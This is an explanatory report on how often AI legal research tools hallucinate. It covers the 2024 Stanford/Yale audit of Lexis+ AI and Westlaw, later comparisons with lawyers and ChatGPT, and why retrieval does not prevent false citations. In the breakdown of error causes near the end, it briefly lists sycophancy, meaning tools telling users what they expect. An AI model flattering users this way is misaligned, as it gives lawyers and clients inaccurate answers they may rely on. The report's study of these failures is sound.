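In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a settlement with DoNotPay, a legal AI company that had advertised its consumer service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The order, which became final in February 2025, also bars it from claiming that the service can replace a professional unless it has evidence.

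The DoNotPay case is an imperfect guide to the legal exposure of the large research companies, which sell to lawyers, tell them to check the output and say they test their products. Their exposure would depend on whether those tests support their advertising, and the case did not address a claim like "nearly zero".

The Lanham Act, a federal statute, lets competitors sue over false advertising. Magesh and colleagues suggest that customers can too, but the Supreme Court wrote in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that misled buyers cannot sue under the act. A law firm would need another basis, such as contract or negligence. Magesh and colleagues also cite a Canadian case against an airline to show that a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells people. Unlike the airline's customer, a lawyer has a professional duty to verify the answer, and a vendor could point to both that duty and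 its own warnings. Since its launch, Westlaw's tool has carried a notice that it "can occasionally produce inaccuracies".

### What a lawyer can find out

The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand the tools they use. A New York State Bar Association task force says this includes the tools' "benefits, risks and ethical implications", and California's guidance is similar. Magesh and colleagues argue that lawyers cannot fully meet this duty without specific information about each product, which no vendor had provided when they wrote. Without it, a lawyer can either check every statement and citation, losing some of the time the tool was supposed to save, or check less without knowing the risk.

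Dahn responds that the tools are worth using even if lawyers check everything, because they give a quick overview and lead to the right sources faster. Customers told his company that the product "saves hours". That may well be true, but it doesn't help a lawyer identify which answers need the most care.

Large firms can run their own trials. Paul Weiss, which has annual revenue of more than $2 billion, evaluated Harvey internally but published no quantitative results. Small practices can rarely afford such trials, and they learn little from other firms' mistakes. After a hallucination at Sullivan & Cromwell, another large firm, came to light in 2026, Artificial Lawyer noted that the firm had not publicly named the tool involved.

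That leaves a lawyer's own experience with the tool. Under the ABA's 2024 opinion, that experience may justify checking a specialist tool's output less. But experience is a good guide only if the lawyer notices the errors. A lawyer who never opens the cited cases won't see that they fail to support an answer, will remember the answer as correct, and will trust the tool more next time.

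## What did the first independent audit of legal research tools find?

Magesh and colleagues, a team from Stanford and Yale, tested three legal research products on the same 202 questions from March to May 2024. They checked the answers and their sources by hand. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each gave false or wrongly sourced information on about one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on one in three. The companies have since largely replaced these products.

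### How the team ran the test

The team wrote or adapted 162 of the questions and took another 20 each from a bar exam preparation course and LegalBench, a public collection of legal tests for language models.

| Group | Questions | What they cover | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Established rules and doctrines, bar exam problems, how one Supreme Court decision treated another | What are the four fair use factors? |
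| Specific to a jurisdiction or time | 70 | Disagreements between circuits, recent changes in the law, local court rules | In the Sixth Circuit, must employers accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Requests that rest on a mistake about the law | A request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | The author, year or correct citation of a decision | What year was *Riley v. Albany Savings Bank* decided? |

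The graders could check the answers to most questions against a source, such as the bar course's answer key, a court's website or news coverage of a split between circuits. For a few questions about legal doctrines, they relied on their own knowledge of the law.

On March 22, 2024, before testing began, the team preregistered the questions by depositing them with a research registry. Preregistration guards against researchers trying many questions and keeping the ones a tool gets wrong, which can produce almost any error rate. The team had tried only one of the questions beforehand, one about abortion law. It later reworded 15, mostly to make clear that a question about local rules concerned a federal court. Leaving out those 15 lowers the legal products' hallucination rates by only one or two percentage points.

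The researchers pasted each question into a new conversation, so no answer could draw on an earlier one. They tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI between March 22 and April 22, and Westlaw's tool between May 23 and 27. For comparison, they put the questions to GPT-4, OpenAI's general model, which had to answer from its training alone. They instructed it to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

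### How reliable the grading was

One of three graders labeled each response accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, using the scheme described earlier. As noted earlier, a fourth grader agreed with the first label on 85.4% of a sample. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, since there are only three labels to choose from. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

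The team reports a kappa of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means the graders agreed no more often than they would by chance and 1 means they always agreed. That implies a chance agreement of about 37%, so the graders improved on chance by about 49 percentage points out of a possible 63.

The standard was strict. Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, pointed out in 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools* that an answer making five points failed if one was wrong. Under the grading instructions, a false statement counted against a response even if it was irrelevant to the question. The "hallucinated" label therefore covers errors that vary widely in seriousness. In one response, Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. But a response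 could also fail for leaving the court's name out of a citation when the question asked for one in the format of the *Bluebook*, the standard American citation guide.

Formatting errors can explain little of the result, though. Only ten questions asked for a *Bluebook* citation, and those questions produced four of Westlaw's 66 hallucinated responses and one of Lexis+ AI's 34.

### Overall results

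The article's percentages differ by a point in a few places, so the table uses the counts in the article's appendix. The last column gives the share of responses that were hallucinated, excluding incomplete ones.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
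| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4, without search | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI tied for the lowest hallucination rate across all 202 questions. But Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer to only 74 questions, and 34 of those answers were hallucinated. A useless tool that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero on this measure.

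Excluding incomplete responses changes the ranking. Lexis+ AI still has the lowest rate, at 21%, but the other two legal products move to within a few points of GPT-4. Magesh and colleagues chart this comparison without printing the values, but their written findings are consistent with the counts. They report that Lexis+ AI's rate is significantly lower than those of the other two legal products, and that the answers these two do give are not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

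A firm choosing a product needs to know how often it will get a usable answer, so it should look at all three shares. The last column is more useful to a lawyer who already has an answer. It somewhat overstates the risk because it excludes all "incomplete" responses, which include correct answers without citations as well as refusals. Counting the uncited answers would lower the rates, but the appendix does not list them separately. The difference is probably small for Ask Practical Law AI, since 62% of its responses were refusals according to the first version of the study.

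GPT-4 had the highest hallucination rate, but it also answered more questions accurately than Westlaw's tool (98 against 85). Much of that gap comes from the factual recall questions, where 23 of Westlaw's 30 responses were incomplete. On the 150 questions in the two groups of research questions, GPT-4 gave 69 accurate answers and Westlaw's tool gave 67. Westlaw's tool hallucinated less often on these questions (56 times against 68) but gave more incomplete responses (27 against 13).

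This is a surprisingly small benefit from access to Westlaw's databases, especially as the tool appeared to run on GPT-4 itself. Lexis+ AI answered 100 of the same 150 questions accurately, so a product with a legal database could do much better. However, the comparison with GPT-4 does not isolate the effect of the search. The instruction not to hedge may have led GPT-4 to answer questions it would otherwise have declined, and the vendors do not publish the instructions their products give the model.

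The products also gave some very good answers. When asked about the test for whether an invention is too obvious to patent, Westlaw's tool correctly explained that the Supreme Court had rejected a rigid version of it in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007). The team thought the tools could be valuable as a first step in research, and better for that purpose than keyword searches or a general chatbot.

### Longer answers, more errors

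Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, Lexis+ AI's 219 and Ask Practical Law AI's 175, not counting refusals. Magesh and colleagues suggest that length is one reason for Westlaw's high hallucination rate. A longer answer makes more statements that could be false, and one false statement is enough for the whole answer to count as a hallucination. Longer answers also take lawyers more time to check.

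Length could account for a little under half of the gap between the two products, according to a rough calculation that assumes errors in Lexis+ AI's answers occur independently and at a constant rate per word. About 79% of its complete answers, at an average of 219 words, contained no hallucination, and 21% contained at least one. If the answers had been 350 words long, the share without a hallucination would have fallen to 0.79 raised to the power of 350/219, or about 69%. The share with at least one would have risen to 31%, compared with Westlaw's actual figure of 44%.

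Length does not explain Ask Practical Law AI's results, since its answers were the shortest of the three and its rate was slightly higher than Westlaw's. Shorter answers were also not necessarily better for the user, because a brief answer can avoid errors by leaving out an exception the lawyer needs to know about. The grading scheme accepted partial answers, so it would not have penalized the omission.

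### The first version and the redone test

The first version of the study, released on May 23, 2024, had no results for AI-Assisted Research. The team had tested Ask Practical Law AI instead, which drew the criticism described earlier.

LawSites pointed out that the study treated its results as evidence against Thomson Reuters' "nearly zero" claim, but the executive who made the claim had been talking about Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and the team had tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. Lambert then asked the Westlaw tool one of the study's example questions, why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*. Ask Practical Law AI had supplied reasons drawn from copyright law, while the Westlaw tool correctly responded that she had not dissented. One question can't show that a product is reliable, but the different answers did show that results for one Thomson Reuters product might not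 hold for the other.

Lambert also criticized the team's conduct. He wrote that Thomson Reuters had not singled out Stanford, because it had not released the tool to any academic institution. He complained that the study did not mention the substitution until page 9, and suspected that the team had published early to pressure the company into granting access. The team should have put such an important limitation at the front of the paper. But withholding a product from all universities blocks independent testing as effectively as refusing one team.

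Once the team had access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, it tested the tool on all 202 questions. It also rechecked every response it had labeled hallucinated. This barely changed the earlier results, with Ask Practical Law AI's accuracy rising from 19% to 20%. On May 30, the team added the Westlaw results to its own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial: Legal Models Hallucinate* (2024).

The critics were right that the original test had understated what Thomson Reuters could offer, since Westlaw's tool gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also gave almost twice as many hallucinated ones. Legal Tech Monitor's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024) concluded that the tool "did not fare well".

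Because the audit was revised, sources give different headline figures. The journal article gives a range of 17% to 33%. An older abstract by Magesh and colleagues, still on Stanford Law School's website, says only "more than 17%", which omits Westlaw's much higher rate. The Stanford HAI summary puts Westlaw at "more than 34%", slightly above the 32.7% calculated from the published counts.

### How far the results reach

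The audit's questions were deliberately hard, so its rates are not estimates for daily use. Thomson Reuters objected that some questions were of types its customers rarely ask, which can be partly checked against the published counts. Excluding the false premise and factual recall questions, which look least like ordinary research, raises the hallucination rate from 33% to 37% for Westlaw and from 17% to 19% for Lexis+ AI.

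Twenty of the remaining questions were easy, asking only for well-established legal rules such as the fair use factors in the table above. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on nine of these, GPT-4 on one and Lexis+ AI on none. GPT-4 may have had an advantage, because these questions came from LegalBench and could have been in its training data. Since Westlaw's tool also made errors on easy questions, unusual questions cannot fully explain its results. They could explain some of them, because many of the other research questions came from Supreme Court cases and disputes between circuits.

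The sample is small because a person had to enter every question and grade every answer. If the 202 questions were a random sample of similar questions, the 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance in which questions were selected) would be about 12% to 22% for Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate and about 26% to 39% for Westlaw's. The ranges do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two rates. Results for individual types of question are much less certain because most types had only 10 to 20 questions and one had two. The team considered these samples too small for meaningful error estimates.

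The test also does not show how much a tool's answers to the same question vary, because the published results contain only one response per question from each tool. The researchers noticed that the products, particularly Lexis+ AI, were changing during the study.

If the test were repeated with the same questions, vendors might have corrected those particular answers without fixing the underlying weakness. The team could reach the products only by typing its questions into the vendors' systems, so the vendors may have a record of them. The researchers have kept a random half of the dataset private, which helps keep it out of future models' training data but doesn't stop vendors from using questions they have already received.

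The audit also measured only the quality of first answers. Lawyers using these products can ask a follow-up question, rephrase the first one or open the cited cases, and any of these might expose an error, so the results do not measure the quality of the briefs they would go on to write. The audit covered only legal research, and its rates do not apply to tasks such as drafting memoranda or summarizing depositions.

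The products on sale in late 2026 differ from those audited. LawNext's *LexisNexis Launches Lexis+ with Protégé, Replacing Lexis+ AI* (2026) reports that the new platform "fully replaces" Lexis+ AI, which LexisNexis now calls its "first-generation AI experience". However, a note in LexisNexis' *Lexis+ with Protégé* describes the change as a renaming. According to Thomson Reuters' *Faculty Resources*, law schools are moving from AI-Assisted Research to the newer Deep Research.

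Thomson Reuters' *Legal research tools* still lists the older Westlaw product, "Westlaw Edge with AI-Assisted Research", at a lower price than the edition with Deep Research. The name is the same as in 2024, but the company may have changed the model or the search behind it, so the 33% figure may no longer hold even for this product.

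## How do legal products compare with lawyers and general chatbots?

In a July 2025 comparison, three specialist legal products and ChatGPT were about equally accurate on American legal research questions, and all four scored higher than practicing lawyers. The legal products were modestly better than ChatGPT at citing good sources. The comparison did not include Westlaw's or Lexis's tools. In a study published in March 2026, the tools those two companies sell for comparing state laws were less accurate than a general model with an ordinary search system.

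### The Vals AI comparison

The legal research study in Vals AI's *VLAIR* series, published in October 2025, tested Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, which could search the web, on 200 questions. Large law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. They meant the questions to reflect everyday private practice, whereas Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones. Experienced legal researchers from a US law firm answered the same questions and could use anything except generative AI.

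Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where each came from. At least two of them scored each answer, and a third reviewer checked any score of zero. Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score. Authoritativeness, meaning whether the answer cites relevant and valid law, made up 40%. The other 10% was for appropriateness, meaning whether a lawyer could pass the answer straight to a colleague or client.

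| | Accuracy | Authoritativeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three legal products | 80% on average | 76% on average | Between 74% and 78% |
| ChatGPT | 80% | 70% | Between 74% and 78% |
| Lawyers | 71% | Below 70% | 69% |

Counsel Stack came first on all three criteria, but the legal products barely differed from one another or from ChatGPT in accuracy. LawSites lists accuracy scores of 81% for Counsel Stack, 80% for Alexi and 79% for Midpage.

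These scores are averages of points and do not convert directly into error rates. For accuracy, graders gave 3 points to a correct answer with at most minor omissions, 2 or 1 to an answer that was right in substance but had errors or gaps, and 0 to a wrong or missing answer. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* infers that roughly one response in five contained errors, but that is the lowest figure the scores allow. An average of 80% means that answers lost 0.6 points on average. If every flawed answer lost all 3 points, 20% were flawed, but if each lost only 1 point, 60% were. For the lawyers, the same calculation gives a range of 29% to 87% flawed answers.

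Answers lost authoritativeness points for citing a weaker source than the model answer did, such as a lower court's decision, so ChatGPT's lower score does not show that it invented more cases. An answer could still earn 2 of the 3 points if it cited law that had been amended or superseded. On a question about hospital financial assistance, ChatGPT cited an article but no statutes or court decisions. The legal products mostly search their own legal databases, while ChatGPT searches the open web. ChatGPT cited better sources only on questions that needed the most recent information.

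The grading was not always consistent. When asked for the current limits on campaign contributions, ChatGPT told the user to look at the Federal Election Commission's website. The graders still gave this answer an average of half a point, and Vals AI could not explain why. ChatGPT failed to find the right documents for eight questions in all. Midpage had the most trouble. It also failed to find the right documents for eight questions, and it returned nothing for three more.

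The study's design may have helped the AI products. Vendors could withdraw before publication, as vLex did, so a company could keep a poor result private. Each question also came with a hint about where to look, such as "Search federal case law", and Vals AI accepts that the study may therefore not have fully tested the products' ability to find sources. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

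### What "better than lawyers" means

The lawyers had two weeks to return their answers and spent about 23 minutes on each question, according to LawSites. At that pace, the full set would take about 77 hours, a heavy two weeks for one lawyer but a light load if several shared it. Nobody answered follow-up questions. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* argues that the lawyers would have done much better with a strong incentive to keep researching and a supervising partner to send weak answers back. That seems right, although lawyers also do plenty of real research unsupervised in 23 minutes.

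The lawyers lost many points because their answers were brief. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organizations and trade associations. The model answer gives the general rule that it does not, followed by several exceptions. The lawyers relied on the statute's definition and a single court ruling, left out the exceptions and scored 18%, while the AI products scored between 80% and 100%.

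When the AI products failed, they were more likely than the lawyers to score zero. One question asked about a buyer's remedies in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognized the vocabulary of securities law and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80% because they either treated it as a real estate question or missed the right provisions.

The lawyers' errors can also do harm. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that a reader can check a false citation against the record, but nothing in an answer shows that it has left out an authority. Finding the omission requires doing the research again. A client who acted on the lawyers' answer about the FTC could have missed an exception that applied to them.

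Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, three-quarters of the total, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won the rest by an average of 9. Those margins would put the AI products about 21 points ahead overall, but their actual lead was between 5 and 9. Vals AI must have calculated the margins on a different basis from the overall scores, which are the safer guide.

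A Stanford study from June 2026 also favors AI over experts, but on a different measure. In *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, Toohey (2026) describes how 16 professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions and then graded answers without knowing whether they came from colleagues or a language model. The AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Williams notes that the professors judged which answer was better for students, and that nobody measured correctness against a known standard. Their preferences do not establish that the AI's citations were sound, though professors would presumably notice a glaring error in their own field.

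### A randomized trial with law students

The Vals AI study tested lawyers and AI separately, but in practice a lawyer uses the tool and then edits the result. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested that arrangement in a randomized trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan completed six assignments, including drafting a persuasive letter and analyzing a complaint. They worked with Vincent AI (the 2024 version of vLex's retrieval-based product), o1-preview (an early OpenAI "reasoning" model, which plans a response before writing it) or no AI. The March 2025 working paper covers 127 students, and the published version covers 137, according to Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*

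vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) quotes a working paper that found 3 hallucinations in work done with Vincent AI, 4 in work done without AI and 11 in work done with o1-preview. vLex used these counts to claim that its product "hallucinates even less than human researchers", but a difference of one error cannot support that claim. The published abstract says only that Vincent AI "avoids introducing more hallucinations".

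If all 127 students finished all six assignments and the three conditions were equally common, each condition covered about 254 assignments. The hallucination rate would then be roughly one per 85 assignments with Vincent AI, one per 64 without AI and one per 23 with o1-preview. Even the difference between the two tools could be due to chance. If both had the same underlying rate and the errors were independent, a split at least as uneven as the observed 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time. The trial is reasonable evidence that retrieval helps, and it is a rare measurement of how often people make such errors without AI.

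These rates are far below those in the 2024 audit, but students in the trial could correct the tools' answers before handing in their work for grading.

Both tools made the students faster, with productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six assignments. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that o1-preview also improved the quality of the work by about 10% to 28% on four assignments, and Vincent AI by 8% to 15%. Most of the improvement was in clarity, organization and professionalism, which have little to do with false authority. o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three assignments. Evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, while OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their products.

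### Tests published in 2026

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) is the most substantial independent test of the market leaders since the 2024 audit, but it covers only one specialized feature. Westlaw and Lexis sell AI tools that survey the law of all 50 states on a topic. The study tested these tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, such as whether a state allows officials to deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. The correct answers came from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling.

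In the results below, precision is the share of a tool's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of the true "yes" answers that it found.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI's Protégé survey tool | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best general model with standard retrieval | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA, a Stanford research system | 83% | 76% | 87% |
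| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The two commercial tools made opposite kinds of errors. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often, and often cited a source that didn't support the answer. On the food stamp question it wrongly listed 20 states, in some cases because it treated a law on deducting child support as if it covered food stamps. Lexis's tool missed more than two-thirds of the laws it should have found. Its answers also changed when the team asked about three states at a time instead of all 50. Half of the 24 answers they compared were different, and accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

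The comparison has some weaknesses. Westlaw's tool limits questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the context from their questions. Some of them had also helped to build STARA. They checked STARA's apparent errors by hand and raised its score to 92%, but did not do the same for the commercial tools because those had produced too many errors to review in full. A fair comparison therefore uses STARA's uncorrected score of 83%.

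That check also showed that in 135 cases, STARA had found a law that the government's lawyers had missed. At least 8% of the answers in the official tables were therefore wrong, even though specialists had spent months on them. Omission seems to be the typical human error here, as it was in the Vals AI study.

Thomson Reuters' post *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports the company's own test of CoCounsel Legal on 50 tasks, each of which would take a lawyer about six hours. Experienced attorneys preferred CoCounsel's response to the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. Its response was no better than the expert's on the other tasks, and the post does not include an error rate or the share of responses that were worse.

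Alexander, who is responsible for CoCounsel's reliability, sides with the auditors against Dahn's 2024 view and writes that misgrounded citations "can be more dangerous" than fabricated ones. The company's test records the two separately, but the post does not give a count for each. Those counts would be more useful to a lawyer than the 40% figure.

Other public tests are narrow or small. Vals AI's February 2025 evaluation covered CoCounsel, Vincent AI and Harvey, but tested mainly document tasks rather than case-law research. The same month, three law librarians compared Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and Vincent AI on three research scenarios, too few to estimate an error rate. LawNext's *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) reports that all three products handled basic questions competently, with occasional inconsistencies.

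As of December 2026, large gaps remain:

| Product | Independent public tests | Apparently still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw and CoCounsel Legal | AI-Assisted Research (2024), document tasks (2025), state surveys (2026) | Deep Research |
| Lexis+ with Protégé | State surveys (2026) | Ordinary case-law research |
| Vincent AI | Document tasks (2025), student trial of the 2024 version | Error rate of its research answers |
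| Harvey | Document tasks (2025) | American case-law research |

Harvey may also have been tested on Singapore law. An anonymous forum post, *Found a benchmark report on GPT sol, Harvey and Lucio AI*, describes a benchmark on which Harvey scored 7.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 39.2%. Without the questions and grading rules, these scores are a reason to look for the benchmark, but not yet to avoid Harvey.

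Williams, who works for New York's state courts, found that the state bar association's ethics guidance tells lawyers to vet tools for reliability, even though the association acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. He adds that the studies that do exist cannot be compared because they measure different tasks in different ways.

### Has the advantage over general models shrunk?

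The accuracy gap between legal products and general chatbots has probably narrowed. Lexis+ AI was 16 points ahead of GPT-4 in the 2024 audit, but a year later ChatGPT matched the legal products in the Vals AI study. The two studies used different products, questions and grading, so they do not measure a trend. By then ChatGPT could also search the web, a form of the retrieval that had set the legal products apart. Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI told Artificial Lawyer that general models had also become less prone to hallucinate, and that the remaining gap in sourcing might continue to narrow.

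Neither study asked the tools to draft a court filing, which is where chatbots have caused the most trouble. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gave 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. It counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

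Those rates are per citation, and the documents averaged about 11 citations each. If errors occurred independently, a brief with ten citations would contain at least one false one about 12% of the time at GPT-4o's rate and about 49% of the time at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower both figures. But Liu and colleagues did not count real cases cited for the wrong point, so the full rate of citation errors is higher. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and no public test appears to have measured the newest general models with web search on American case-law research.

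The distinction between legal products and general chatbots is also becoming less clear. *Legal AI* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, says that Anthropic launched Claude for Legal in May 2026 with connections to Westlaw, Practical Law, CoCounsel and Harvey. Lawyers can now use a general model to search the databases that legal publishers present as their main advantage. The legal products' lead over ChatGPT in sourcing came partly from exclusive access to such databases, so they may not have the same lead over a general model that can also search them.

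## Why does retrieving real documents not prevent false citations?

A database of genuine cases guarantees only that the cases exist. The software still has to find the right ones, and the language model has to interpret them correctly and cite each one for a claim it supports. In the 2024 audit, Magesh and colleagues found that poor searches contributed to nearly half of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, while Westlaw's tool more often misinterpreted documents that looked relevant.

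### Following one question through the system

Vendors publish few details of their designs, but legal RAG systems generally follow the same sequence of steps. In an example from Taranukhin and Shwartz, a user who lost a case to the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. That is the ordinary limit under Rule 4(a)(1)(A), but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives this user 60 days.

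The system first has to turn the question into a search. A lawyer would first identify the issue, which is whether the deadline changes when the government is a party, but the user hasn't asked about that. If the system searches only for the user's words, it may retrieve material on appeals over veterans' benefits, which have their own deadlines, and give a fluent answer to a different question. In the audit, one bar exam problem asked whether a court should dismiss a suit over a fatal plane crash. The real issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

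The search itself can work in two ways. A keyword search scores documents by how often they contain the words of the query, and gives more weight to rare words. It could miss Rule 4(a)(1)(B), which refers to "a United States agency" and doesn't name the department. An embedding search compares meanings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes an embedding for the question and returns the texts whose embeddings are closest to it, often using this measure:

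similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q and d are the embeddings of the question and the document, treated as arrows in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The score is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction. The 30-day rule and the 60-day rule would both score highly because both set deadlines for civil appeals, but the score doesn't show which one applies. When the auditors asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. To the user, such a source looks real and on topic.

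The software then ranks the results and passes only the top few to the language model. Some systems improve the order with a reranker, a second model that processes the question and each result together. If the 60-day rule falls just below the cutoff, the language model never receives it, and nothing in the answer shows that it is missing. A trial court's order can also outrank the Supreme Court decision that displaced it, unless the designers build the court, the date and citator data into the ranking.

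Most systems rank passages rather than whole documents because developers split long documents in advance. Splitting Rule 4 between its two parts would produce a passage with the 30-day limit but not the exception. In the audit, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*. The opinion describes that law, but the court struck it down. Poor splitting could cause an error like this, though the auditors could see only which documents the tool retrieved, not which passages the model received.

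Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, tested how often software retrieves passages from the wrong document after splitting documents into passages. They searched 362 nondisclosure agreements, which are nearly identical apart from details such as names and dates. More than 95% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong agreement. Adding a summary of the source document, about 150 characters long, to each passage greatly reduced such errors across four sets of legal documents. Court opinions are less uniform than these contracts, so the 95% figure is an extreme case.

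Next, the language model writes the answer, using both the retrieved passages and what it learned in training. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model's training data may contain far more text supporting a general rule than a special one, and that the model may follow the general rule even when the passages contradict it. It could therefore answer "30 days" even when the retrieved passages contain the 60-day rule. The model can also misread a passage. Westlaw's tool reported that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognized players' rights in the digital content they created in the game *Second Life*, but the passage described an announcement by the defendant.

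Models can make unsupported claims even when given the right documents. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) gave three models passages taken only from the cases that legal experts had used to answer the same questions. At least 20% of the claims in each model's answers still had no support in those passages. Some were harmless context, but when the team examined 25 of the best-performing model's unsupported claims, it judged about 58% to be hallucinations, including misapplied legal tests and confusion between "shall not" and "may not".

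Finally, the system attaches citations. The model may write them while drafting the answer, or a separate program may match finished sentences to documents. Either way, a citation to Rule 4(a)(1)(A) would look right beside the 30-day answer.

### Where the audited tools went wrong

The auditors compared each hallucinated answer with the list of documents the tool had retrieved and inferred what had caused the error. For each product, the table shows the share of hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to.

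| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval: the search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority: the source came from the wrong court or place, concerned the wrong statute, or was no longer good law | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error: the model misread or misapplied the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |

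Sycophancy contributed to 6% or less for each product. The shares add up to more than 100% because one answer can have several causes. For example, a poor search may return a case on the wrong statute, which the model then cites. When the auditors asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in the Tax Court. The auditors could not tell whether the excerpt left out the crucial information or the model ignored it.

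Westlaw's tool gave about twice as many hallucinated answers as Lexis+ AI (66 against 34), so the percentages make its search look much better than Lexis's. Poor retrieval contributed to similar numbers of these answers, about 16 for Lexis and 13 for Westlaw, as did inapplicable authority, with about 13 and 15. Reasoning errors contributed to about 10 for Lexis and 40 for Westlaw, which accounts for almost the whole difference between the two products. Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw's tool needed to reason more carefully about the documents it retrieved.

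These counts leave out searches that failed without producing a false answer. Westlaw's tool gave more incomplete responses than Lexis+ AI did, so Westlaw's search may have failed more often than the counts show.

### Three false answers and their real sources

When Lexis+ AI answered a question about the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, its search had no relevant document to find. An embedding search can return the closest text it has, even if the match is poor, unless the designers set a minimum score. Magesh and colleagues think the search returned *Luther v. Locke* because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the order, about 900 words long, used the word "judge" nine times. The model then presented the order as one of Wilgarten's "notable opinions", although it was unpublished and only one unrelated case had cited it. The answer even mentioned that the plaintiff was appealing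 a decision by a Judge Ellis. Checking the retrieved text for the name "Wilgarten" would have exposed the problem.

Lexis+ AI had a more relevant source for its abortion answer, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, but the answer applied *Casey*'s overruled undue burden test. Old opinions keep their wording after the law changes, so every decision in a database that applied *Casey*'s test still contains it. To catch the error, the tool would have had to check whether the cases discussed in *Reynolds* were still good law, as well as *Reynolds* itself.

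Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake in the audit, but for a different reason. Its search found documents containing the correction, but the model failed to use it. The tool cited three of Thomson Reuters' guides for the undue burden test, although all three discuss the end of *Roe* and *Casey* and one has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

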